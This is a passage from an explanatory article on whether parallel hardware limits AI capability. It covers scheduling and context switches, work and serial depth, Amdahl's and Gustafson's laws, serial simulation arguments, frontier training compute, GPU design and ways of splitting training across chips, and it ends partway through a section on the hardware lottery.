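# Whether hardware parallelism is a real bottleneck for AI capability

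## Time-slicing, concurrency and parallel hardware

Parallel computing uses several processors at once on one job. Companies train and run today's AI systems this way, on clusters of many thousands of chips, and people disagree about how much the supply of those chips limits what AI can do. Some argue that parallel hardware only saves time, since a single processor could carry out the same computation one step after another. Others reply that this saving is essential, because nobody could have trained a modern model without it. A third group thinks the limit lies in the algorithms, the data, or the steps that must run in order, which extra chips cannot speed up.

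All of these positions rely on ideas that computer scientists developed decades before modern AI. The oldest idea concerns how one processor can run many programs.

### How one processor runs many programs

A processor core executes one stream of instructions. A laptop has only a few cores but keeps hundreds of programs going by time-slicing, which means the operating system gives each program a short turn on a core. It switches between programs so quickly that the user sees them all advance.

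A process is a running program. Its state at any moment consists of the contents of its memory and of the core's registers, a small set of storage slots inside the core. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. To pause a process, the operating system only has to copy the registers into memory. It can later copy them back to resume the process where it stopped.

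Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) point out in *Mechanism*, a chapter of their operating-systems textbook, that the operating system is not running while a process occupies the core, so it cannot take the core back on its own. Early Macintosh systems relied on each process to give up the core, which it did whenever it requested a service such as opening a file. If a process fell into an endless loop, the user had to reboot. Modern machines use a timer interrupt instead. At start-up the operating system sets a hardware timer to go off every few milliseconds. Each time it does, the hardware halts the current process, saves its registers and jumps to a fixed routine in the operating system. The scheduler, the part of the operating system that chooses what runs next, then either lets the same process continue or picks another. To change processes, the operating system performs a context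 switch, in which it stores the state of the old process, loads the state of the new one and returns from the interrupt into the new process.

Schedulers use different rules to choose which process to run next. The simplest, round robin, goes through the waiting processes in a fixed order. The current Linux scheduler tracks how much time each task has had. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, it skips tasks that have exceeded their fair share and runs the remaining task with the earliest deadline. This favours tasks with short turns, which keeps interactive programs responsive. *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) describes the same saving and restoring of state on recent graphics processors as on ordinary processors.

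### What time-slicing costs and when it saves time

Suppose three tasks, A, B and C, arrive together, and each needs 30 ms of computing and nothing else. Ignoring the cost of switching, they finish at these times:

| Schedule | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core, one task after another | 30 ms | 60 ms | 90 ms | 60 ms |
| One core, turns of 10 ms | 70 ms | 80 ms | 90 ms | 80 ms |
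| Three cores | 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |

Taking turns does not finish the batch any sooner, because one core still needs 90 ms to do 90 ms of computing. A and B finish later than they would have in a plain queue, which is why *Scheduling* (2020), a later chapter of the same textbook, rates round robin among the worst policies for finishing times. But C gets its first turn after 20 ms instead of 60, and a quick start matters a good deal to a person at a keyboard. Three cores finish everything in 30 ms, though the total computing is still 90 ms.

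Switching also takes time. *Scheduling* uses an exaggerated figure to show the trade-off. If a switch took 1 ms, turns of 10 ms would waste roughly a tenth of the machine's time, and turns of 100 ms less than a hundredth. Real switches are much faster. According to *Mechanism*, they took about 6 microseconds (millionths of a second) on a 1996 processor and take less than 1 microsecond on processors ten or more times as fast. The blog post *Measuring context switching and memory overheads for Linux threads* (2018) reports benchmarks of 1.2 to 1.5 microseconds for a switch between two threads (streams of instructions within one program) on a single core. At 1.5 microseconds each, the eight switches in the example above add 12 microseconds to 90 ms, or about one part in 7,500.

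That figure leaves out an indirect delay, which can be much larger. A core keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory close by, and a new process has to refill the cache with its own data. *Quantifying The Cost of Context Switch* (Li, Ding and Shen, 2007) measured this delay using two processes that passed a one-byte message back and forth on a machine with a 512 KB cache. Each process ran through an array of numbers between messages. The switch alone took 3.8 microseconds, and with small arrays the total stayed below 9. Once the two arrays together no longer fitted in the cache, the total rose to between 39 and 203 microseconds, and with the least favourable order of access it reached about 1,500. Eight switches of 1,500 microseconds would add 12 ms, or 13%, to the example. The machine is old and Li and colleagues designed the workload to provoke the effect, so an ordinary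 program on a current machine probably loses much less time. For tasks that only compute, time-slicing adds some overhead but doesn't remove any capability.

A single core can finish a set of tasks sooner by switching between them if some of them have to wait. *Scheduling* works through a case with two jobs that each need 50 ms of computing. Job A computes in five bursts of 10 ms and waits 10 ms for a disk between bursts, while job B computes without a pause. If the core runs A to the end and then B, it sits idle during A's four waits and the pair takes 140 ms. If the operating system gives the core to B whenever A is waiting, both jobs are done at 100 ms. Switching saves 40 ms without extra hardware, but the saving can never exceed the time the core would otherwise have spent idle. The same method works for a program that waits for a reply over a network, where the delays are often longer.

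### Concurrency, parallelism and the second core

Programmers distinguish concurrency from parallelism. Concurrency means that several tasks are in progress over the same period, whether or not they execute at the same instant. Parallelism means that several operations execute at the same instant on separate hardware. The Go Blog's *Concurrency is not parallelism* summarizes a talk on the difference by Rob Pike, one of the designers of the programming language Go, describing concurrency as "dealing with" lots of things at once and parallelism as "doing" them. The three tasks taking turns on one core are concurrent but not parallel, while on three cores they are both. Parallelism can also occur inside a single task, for instance when a chip adds many pairs of numbers in one step.

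This last case blurs the idea of "one processor" a little. Blelloch and Maggs note in *Parallel Algorithms* that even a single-processor computer can have several arithmetic units and can start one operation before the previous one is complete. The contrast between one processor and many is therefore a useful idealisation.

Adding a second core to a single-core machine can at most double its operations per second. The gain tends to be smaller because the cores share other parts of the machine. Amdahl (1967), an IBM computer designer, estimated that putting two processors side by side with a shared memory would give 1.8 times the performance for 2.2 times the hardware. He attributed the shortfall in performance to collisions over memory.

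A second core does not shorten a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For example, if a program has to square a number, add one, and repeat this a thousand times, a second core can't start the last five hundred rounds until the first five hundred are finished. Given enough time and memory, one core can do the work of two by alternating between their tasks, but adding a second core does not always halve the running time.

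### Work and serial depth

How much a computation can gain from more processors depends on two quantities. Adding the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 illustrates both.

Adding the eight numbers in order gives the running totals 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31. This takes seven additions, and each one after the first depends on the total before it. The numbers can also be added in pairs. The four pairs sum to 4, 5, 14 and 8, pairing those sums gives 9 and 22, and one last addition gives 31. This also takes seven additions, but they fall into three rounds, and the additions within a round don't depend on each other.

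Work is the total number of operations, which is seven for both methods. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which is seven for the running total and three for the tree of pairs. Blelloch and Maggs state that adding n numbers with a tree takes n − 1 additions and has a depth of log₂ n when n is a power of two. For a million numbers, the depth rounds up to only 20.

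If each addition takes one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and processors exchange results instantly, one processor needs 7 ns with either method. The running total still takes 7 ns with more processors, but the tree takes 4 ns with two and 3 ns with four. Eight processors also need 3 ns for the tree, because its first round has only four additions. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) state this as a limit of n/2 useful processors for a sum of n numbers.

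For work W, depth D and p processors, the running time is at least W/p, because p processors can do at most p operations per step, and at least D, because the operations in the longest chain must run one after another. Brent's theorem gives an upper bound of roughly W/p + D steps. The proof in Blelloch and Maggs counts the steps in each round. A round with k independent operations takes k/p steps on p processors, plus at most one more if the division leaves a remainder. Over all D rounds, the k/p terms add up to W/p and the remainders add at most D steps. For eight numbers and two processors, the upper bound is 6.5 steps, and the actual number, as above, is 4. As long as W/D is much larger than p, adding processors reduces the running time almost in proportion. Once p exceeds W/D, depth is the main limit and further processors are mostly idle.

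The same sum shows the difference between latency, the delay before one result is complete, and throughput, the amount of work completed per second. Suppose four processors have to add up a long stream of lists, each with eight numbers. If they share each list by the tree method, every list takes 3 ns and they finish about 330 million lists per second. If each processor instead adds up its own list in order, a list takes 7 ns, but the four together finish about 570 million per second. The tree method has lower latency, but separate lists give higher throughput because they keep all four processors busy. In the tree method, two processors are idle in the second round and three in the last.

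Assuming that processors exchange results instantly was generous. Blelloch and Maggs concede that no real machine gives every processor access to a common memory in a single step, and messages between processors also take time. If four processors start with two numbers each and a message takes 10 ns, the tree needs three rounds of additions at 1 ns each and two rounds of messages, for a total of 23 ns. A single processor that already holds all eight numbers needs only 7 ns. Splitting a job across processors saves time only when each has enough work to do between messages.

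A familiar method for solving a problem may also have more depth than the problem requires. For example, suppose each item in a list holds only the address of the next. The familiar way to find the end is to follow every link in order, which takes a million steps for a million items. Blelloch and Maggs describe an alternative called pointer jumping. In each round, every item simultaneously replaces the address it holds with the address held by the item it points to. This doubles the length of the links, so after 20 rounds every item points to the end. Pointer jumping takes more total work, up to 20 million look-ups instead of one million.

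Mergesort shows how one serial step can limit the speedup from parallel hardware. It splits a list in half, sorts the halves separately and merges them. The halves are independent, so two processors can sort them simultaneously, and with further splitting, many processors can share the work. But the usual way of merging passes over the items one at a time. The last merge covers all n items, so the depth stays proportional to n however many processors there are. A parallel method of merging removes this limit.

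### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's 1967 paper was about the work that cannot be done in parallel. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "housekeeping", the management of data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput by a factor of five to seven at most, and that effort spent on it was wasted unless sequential processing improved nearly as much.

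The paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name expresses the reasoning in terms of speedup, which *Parallel Optimization* (2026), a textbook, defines as the time the fastest serial program takes on one processor divided by the time the parallel program takes on several. (The word "fastest" matters. Pointer jumping would look much better against itself on one processor than against simply following the links.) Let the job take one unit of time on a single processor, and let s be the share of that time that goes on serial parts. With p processors the serial parts still take s, and the rest shrinks at best to (1 − s)/p. Hence

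speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

With a serial fraction of s = 1% and p = 1,000 processors, the speedup is about 91. A job that takes 100 hours on one processor has one serial hour and 99 hours that can be divided among the processors. A thousand processors reduce the 99 hours to six minutes, for a total of an hour and six minutes. Ten thousand reduce them to 36 seconds, which raises the speedup to 99. Adding more processors cannot raise it past 100, because the serial hour remains.

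Twenty-one years later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States obtained results on a 1,024-processor machine that seemed to contradict Amdahl's formula. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,021 for an analysis of stress in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow. He put the serial share of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8%, for which the formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

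Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. People who get a bigger machine enlarge the problem, say with a finer grid, until it again fills the time they are willing to wait. The parallel part grows with the machine, while program loading, start-up and the like stay roughly as they were. Let s′ be the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. The same enlarged job on one processor would take s′ + (1 − s′)p, which gives

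scaled speedup = p + (1 − p)s′

With s′ = 1% and p = 1,000 this comes to 990, against 91 from Amdahl's formula with what looks like the same 1%.

The two 1% figures differ because Amdahl's s is the serial share of the running time on one processor, whereas Gustafson's s′ is the serial share on the parallel machine. A job that spends 1% of its time on serial parts when run on a thousand processors would spend only about 0.001% on them when run on one. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 990. Conversely, the 100-hour job above has s = 1%, but on a thousand processors its serial hour takes up 91% of the running time. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) shows this algebraically by rewriting Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form, with a parallel share that rises as processors are added.

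The difference in measurement probably also explains part of why the Sandia results seemed so dramatic. Under Gustafson's formula, speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors imply an s′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8%, very close to the range he gave for s. He apparently measured his serial shares on the parallel machine, and if so, they should not have been used in Amdahl's formula.

So the two laws do not contradict each other, and the disagreement is about what people use processors for. Gustafson's argument assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the problem grows. *Parallel Optimization* agrees that it usually does, but this depends on how the problem grows. Gustafson lists both the resolution of the grid and the number of time steps among the things that users increase. A finer grid gives the processors more to do at each step, but more time steps add serial work that extra processors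 cannot shorten, since a simulation normally needs the state at one moment to compute the next.

Both kinds of use are still common enough for the computer industry to measure them separately. *SPEC CPU* (2026), which describes a new edition of a standard set of processor benchmarks, pairs SPECspeed with Amdahl's law and SPECrate with Gustafson's. SPECspeed fixes the job and measures how quickly the machine completes it. SPECrate runs more copies as the machine gets bigger and aims to hold the time constant. Two of the new benchmarks imitate a programmer compiling a large project, with thousands of separate compiler commands that keep every core busy until all of them have finished. Adding cores shortens the total time, up to a point, but doesn't make any single file compile faster.

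## The view that parallel hardware only saves time

The view that parallel hardware only saves time rests on the fact that one processor can do the work of many by alternating between their tasks. If p processors finish a computation in T steps, one processor with as much memory as all of them combined can finish it in roughly pT steps. On this view, one chip could eventually compute anything that a cluster of 100,000 chips can, so a shortage of chips delays AI but does not limit what it can do.

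### How one processor imitates many

The standard proof uses an idealised parallel machine whose processors share one memory and work in lockstep. At each step, every processor reads one or two numbers from memory, performs one operation and writes the result back. A single processor can simulate this machine by keeping a copy of every processor's registers in its own memory and reproducing each parallel step in two passes. In the first pass, it goes through the processors one at a time, loading each one's registers, reading its inputs from memory, performing its operation and adding the result to a list. In the second pass, it writes all the listed results to memory.

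Without the waiting list, the imitation would go wrong. Suppose the memory holds x = 3 and y = 5, and in the same step one processor copies x into y while another copies y into x. On the parallel machine, both processors read before either writes, so the values swap. A single processor that wrote each result immediately would set y to 3, then copy that 3 back into x and lose the 5. If two processors write to the same place in the same step, the single processor follows the parallel machine's rule for such conflicts, such as keeping the value from the lower-numbered processor.

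Each turn takes a small, fixed number of operations, so one parallel step takes about p turns and the whole computation about pT. The only extra memory needed is a modest amount for one set of registers and one pending result per simulated processor. Chips in a cluster have separate memories and exchange messages, but a single processor can simulate a message by copying data from one region of its memory to another. Computers round after each addition of fractional numbers, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. The simulation keeps the cluster's order, so its rounding errors are the same.

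The figure pT is often too high, because the single processor can skip the turns of idle processors. Four processors that add eight numbers in pairs take three steps, or 12 turns, but only seven of those turns contain an addition. One processor therefore needs only about as many steps as there are operations. With p processors, Brent's upper bound is W/p + D steps, where W is the number of operations and D is the depth. For a computation with a billion operations and a depth of 1,000, one processor needs a billion steps, a thousand processors need at most 1,001,000, and a million processors need at most 2,000. The million processors are at least 500,000 times faster than the single one, but they reach the same answer.

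The argument also limits how much time parallel hardware can save. If p processors were much more than p times faster than the best serial program, a single processor could simulate them and beat that program too, which is a contradiction. So p processors give a speedup of at most about p, and Amdahl's law lowers that limit for jobs with serial parts. Real programs occasionally do slightly better because each added processor brings its own cache, so the machines being compared no longer have equal memory.

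### Slow neurons and the hundred-step argument

In the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists argued over the importance of parallelism in the brain. The dispute began with an observation about speed that Feldman and Ballard published in 1982. As Fodor and Pylyshyn summarise it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, and people recognise a word or a picture in well under a second. A program that ran on neurons one step at a time would therefore have time for only about 100 steps, whereas computers of the period needed thousands or even millions of instructions for such tasks. Feldman and Ballard's followers concluded that the brain must be massively parallel.

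The argument limits depth to about 100 steps. If recognising a face takes a million operations, the brain must therefore perform 10,000 of them at a time on average. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units working simultaneously, built on this reasoning. For example, *Computing with structured connectionist networks* treats the hundred-step rule as a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour.

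Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "classical" theory that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as a computer program operates on data. They replied that speed depends on how a system is built and has little bearing on what it computes. Their example was the VAX, a popular computer of the time. Most of its programs ran serially, yet almost the entire machine was electrically active at once, and each memory access pulsed a large share of its storage. A serial program can therefore run on parallel hardware. In their view, the hundred-step argument ruled out only the absurd idea that brains and electronic computers run their programs in the same physical way. They also doubted that the firing of a neuron was always the right unit to count, and noted that the classical theory allows several symbolic processes to run in parallel.

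Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that the step limit still excludes a great many algorithms. One way to add two numbers is to keep subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but this method needs a million rounds, which would take nearly three hours at 10 milliseconds each. Even if the brain could fit in ten or a hundred times as many steps as Feldman and Ballard supposed, the method would still be far too slow. Chater and Oaksford added that appealing to the Turing machine, the abstract serial computer that can in principle run any algorithm, doesn't help, because the issue is what a system can do in real time.

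The example supports them, though it does not show that the brain needs parallelism. Extra processors would not help the counting method, since each round depends on the one before. The solution is a better algorithm, such as adding digit by digit, which means working through seven columns. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that hardware does not determine which functions a system can compute given unlimited time. But a brain always works under a time limit, and that limit and the hardware together determine which algorithms are useful.

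### Searle and the Churchlands

The equivalence of serial and parallel machines came up again in a 1990 exchange in *Scientific American*. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols. His answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

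Some critics hoped that parallel networks would escape Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle (1990) replied in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* that a serial machine can carry out any computation a parallel machine can, and that researchers usually ran their networks on serial machines anyway. If the man in the room can do the network's computation and still not understand Chinese, then the computation does not give the network understanding either. Searle also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each doing the job of part of a network. Together they would produce correct answers, though none of them knew Chinese.

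Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, accepted that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed function. They objected to Searle's inference from the gym because no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. They calculated that a fair simulation, with one person for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons and a child for each of the roughly one thousand connections per neuron, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that such a system, if built, would be slow and strange but would probably think. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, also rejects Searle's extension of the argument to connectionist networks.

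Much of this debate is irrelevant to AI capability, which depends on the answers a system gives. Searle assumed from the start that the room gives the right answers, and neither side disputed that serial and parallel machines can produce the same answers.

The Churchlands' own case against serial machines was about speed. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet by the early 1980s computer simulations of object recognition took far longer than a real visual system does. An animal that has to recognise a predator cannot wait for a slow computation, even one that is certain to finish. The Churchlands attributed the brain's advantage to its parallel design, but granted that serial machines are better at tasks with little input and millions of quick, repeated steps.

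The Chinese room would be slower still. A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, performs about two trillion operations to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A man in the room doing one operation a second would need about 63,000 years per token.

### A frontier training run on one chip

Training takes far more computing than producing a single answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations). A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 40% of the peak rate of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, to do that much computing. If the work were spread over 100,000 such chips without further loss of efficiency, it would take about 145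 days.

Some frontier models need less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that "most" allows for larger runs, and tentatively guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

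| Training compute | One chip | 100,000 chips, no further loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 8,000 years | 29 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a commenter's guess for Fable 5.0) | 24,000 years | 87 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 40,000 years | 145 days |

The argument hardly depends on which figure is used, because even a model that took a tenth of McCandlish's ceiling would occupy one chip for 800 years.

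A single chip also lacks the memory to train a very large model. Training commonly uses about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that the optimiser, the procedure that makes the adjustments, keeps between updates. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take about 200 of them to hold this data.

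The imitation argument assumes equal total memory, so its defenders can fairly reply that the owner of the single chip should attach 16 terabytes of cheaper storage. Moving all the data to the chip and back takes about 11 minutes over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so an update based on 10 million tokens requires 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would keep the chip busy for almost 42 hours. In practice the chip would process the tokens in portions, fetching the parameters many times, and would also need space for intermediate results, but the arithmetic would probably still take longer than the transfers. The chip's own memory is too small to train such a model, but with outside storage the main obstacle is time.

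### Deadlines and outside events

The argument proves that one chip with enough memory can, in principle, answer any fixed question that a cluster can answer, but the answer may come too late to be useful. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute, and so is a model that takes 40,000 years to train.

Starting such a run and waiting would not make sense either, because a later run could use better chips and methods. Epoch AI reports that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and it estimates the longest sensible run from trends in chips, methods and budgets. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts L years before the date does an amount of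 useful training proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when L = 1/g, so a company planning a longer run would do better to start later. If chips double in speed every two years and nothing else improves, the best length is about 2.9 years. If chips and methods together become four times as productive each year, the best length is less than nine months.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one chip performs about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2.9 years, roughly 1/14,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Someone with a single chip and a deadline therefore has to settle for a much smaller training run, which generally produces a weaker model if the methods are the same.

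A single processor imitating parallel hardware gives the same outputs only if it receives the same inputs, and in tasks that involve the outside world, the inputs can change while it computes. Suppose a walking robot needs a correction every 10 milliseconds, and 1,000 processors working together can compute one in 5 milliseconds. A single processor would take up to 5 seconds. By then the robot has fallen over, its sensor readings have changed, and the correction is no longer useful. The same problem affects a program that trades shares or defends a network against an attack in progress. It doesn't affect a simulated robot, because the programmer can pause the simulation until the processor has finished.

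## The view that parallel hardware is the limit

People who see parallel hardware as the limit on AI argue that AI improves roughly as fast as computing gets cheaper and more plentiful, and that since the mid-2000s nearly all the extra computing has come from machines that do more operations at once. They accept that one chip could in principle do the same work as a cluster, but their claim is about what researchers can finish in months.

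### Sutton's argument from cheaper computation

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for the first half of this claim. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation end up well ahead of methods built on human expertise. If computers never improved, researchers could make a program better only by adding knowledge to it. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so soon after a typical project ends, a simpler program that uses far more computation can overtake the one built on human knowledge.

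In chess, most researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, using 480 special chess chips working in parallel. Massive search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later did even better with less built-in knowledge.

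Sutton picked these fields with hindsight and measured nothing, so his essay can't show how much of the progress came from computing and how much from better learning methods. His argument also isn't specific to parallel hardware, since it would apply to any cheap source of computation. But the two methods he emphasizes, search and learning, can both be split across chips fairly well. A chess program can examine different moves on different chips, and a network can learn from different examples on different chips.

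### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor's clock sets the pace of its steps. Intel's processors ran at about 5 million ticks per second around 1980 and reached 3.8 billion in 2004. The fastest desktop processors today peak at around 6 billion, less than double the 2004 figure.

The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the clock rate. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that when every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49 of its former level. The transistor's area also shrinks to 0.49, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without getting hotter.

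By the mid-2000s, voltages had fallen to about one volt, and they could not go much lower because transistors would leak too much current when off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves power per transistor roughly unchanged (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1) but halves the transistor's area, so each generation would have doubled the heat per square millimetre.

Chip makers still had more transistors available, and they used them to add cores. If a designer lowers a core's clock speed and voltage to 80% of their original values, the core draws 0.8³, or about 51%, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do up to 1.6 times as many operations, if the program has work for both. Intel dropped its plans for faster single-core chips in 2004 and sold its first dual-core desktop processors the next year.

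### How a GPU works

An ordinary processor core devotes much of its area to running one stream of instructions quickly, with large caches and circuits that predict which way a program will branch. Designers of graphics processing units (GPUs) needed to apply the same short calculation to millions of pixels, so they filled the chip with arithmetic units instead.

Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32. The chip fetches and decodes one instruction for the whole group, and 32 arithmetic units apply it to 32 different sets of numbers. An H100 has 132 blocks with 128 such units each, nearly 17,000 in all, though its clock speed is below 2 billion ticks per second, slower than a good laptop's. The H100 also has circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. These raise its peak speed on 16-bit numbers to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly 15 times the ordinary units' peak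 on 32-bit numbers.

The design leaves some units idle when the code branches. If an instruction sends negative numbers one way and positive numbers another, the group has to run the two branches in turn, using only some of its units for each. Fetching data from memory also takes hundreds of ticks. To hide that delay, each block keeps many groups in progress and switches to another whenever one is waiting. An operating system does the same when a program waits for a disk, but the GPU switches with almost no delay because the registers of every group stay on the chip.

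### From chips to clusters

A typical H100 server, or node, contains eight GPUs. Each GPU can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the others in its node, but usually only about 50 gigabytes per second to GPUs in other nodes. Some newer systems extend the fast links to a rack of 72 GPUs. A cluster may have thousands of nodes, and the difference in speed between these links largely determines how engineers divide a job.

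The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia accounted for about half of them and over 66% of the computing capacity. Chips vary so much that analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, for example, the roughly 800,000 Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 count as 2 million H100s.

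Systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built its Colossus cluster in 122 days and then doubled it to about 200,000 GPUs in another 92. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists the cluster's successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, as the largest known data center, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

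These figures are the capacities of whole sites, and a single training run may use much less. Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, and companies also use such sites to answer customers' queries.

### Why neural networks suit this hardware

A small network might have two layers, each of which takes four numbers and produces four. Each output is a weighted sum of the four inputs, passed through a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each layer therefore has 16 weights, and the network has 32. The training program runs the network on a batch of, say, eight examples and compares the outputs with the right answers. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient for each weight, the optimiser adjusts the weights, and the next batch begins.

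For eight examples, one layer needs 128 multiplications, 96 additions and 32 applications of the simple function, or 256 operations. The multiplications don't depend on each other, so they can all be done in one step. The additions take two rounds and the function takes one more step, which makes the serial depth four. Up to 64 processors could therefore, in principle, share the work almost evenly. Real networks have far more work that can run in parallel. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs that processes 10,000 tokens performs a trillion independent multiplications, and the additions that follow need only 14 rounds.

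The computation also has hardly any branches, so the units in a group rarely have to wait for one another. After fetching a weight from memory, the hardware can use it for every example in the batch, which saves time because moving a number often takes longer than multiplying it.

### Four ways to divide a training run

Suppose two chips, A and B, train the small network together. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each chip holds all 32 weights and processes four of the eight examples. Each chip computes a gradient for every weight from its own examples, then the chips exchange these 32 numbers and average them. If A computes 0.2 for some weight and B computes 0.4, both use 0.3, which is what a single chip would have computed from all eight examples. The exchange happens once per update and stays the same size however many examples each chip processes. But every chip needs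 enough memory for the whole model, although in a common variant each chip stores only a share of the weights and fetches the rest when needed.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Chip A holds the eight first-layer weights that produce the first two intermediate numbers, and chip B holds the other eight. Both chips need all four inputs. In the second layer, A holds the weights that apply to its own two intermediate numbers, so it can start that layer without waiting for B. But each chip then has only part of each of the four output sums. For every example, each chip sends its four partial sums to the other, which comes to 32 numbers for the batch. A deeper network needs such an exchange after every pair of layers, and again during the backward pass. The chips can't continue until the exchange finishes, so engineers usually split layers this way only between chips in the same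 node, where the links are fast.

With pipeline parallelism, chip A holds the first layer and chip B the second. A sends B four numbers per example, and B sends back four gradient values for each. Traffic stays modest even for a large network, because the chips exchange only the values at the boundary between one chip's layers and the next. However, B cannot start until it receives A's output. If A processes the whole batch before sending anything, each chip is idle half the time. Splitting the batch into four portions lets A work during periods one to four and B during periods two to five, so each is idle for one period in five. In general, with p stages and m portions, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1).

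The fourth method, expert parallelism, requires a different kind of network. Suppose the second layer has two versions, called experts, with 16 weights each. A small component, the router, chooses one expert for each example. The network now has 48 weights plus the router's, but each example still uses only 32 of them plus the router's. Chip A holds one expert and chip B holds the other. Both chips keep a copy of the first layer and process four examples each.

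If the router picks B's expert for three of A's examples, A sends B three sets of four numbers and gets three sets back. The router's choices determine both the amount of traffic and the balance of work. If B also keeps three of its own examples and sends one to A, B's expert has six examples to process and A's has only two, so A has to wait. Developers therefore train routers to spread examples evenly.

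Large runs combine these methods. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares the 800 GPUs of a 2016 Google project with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. For the main part of that run, Meta split each layer across 8 chips and divided the layers into 16 stages. Each copy of the model therefore used 128 chips, and 128 copies split the training data between them. Slow links between chips and time spent waiting eventually limit how many chips a run can use.

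### Early GPU training and the hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that neural networks had to wait decades for suitable machines. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns, followed in the 1980s. Most researchers did not take deep networks seriously until three decades later. Ordinary processors fetched data through a narrow channel to memory and were poor at multiplying large tables of numbers. Because these processors improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, few companies wanted to risk money on special hardware that the next general-purpose chip might overtake. The parallel computers that people did build for AI, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, mostly favoured logic-based programs.

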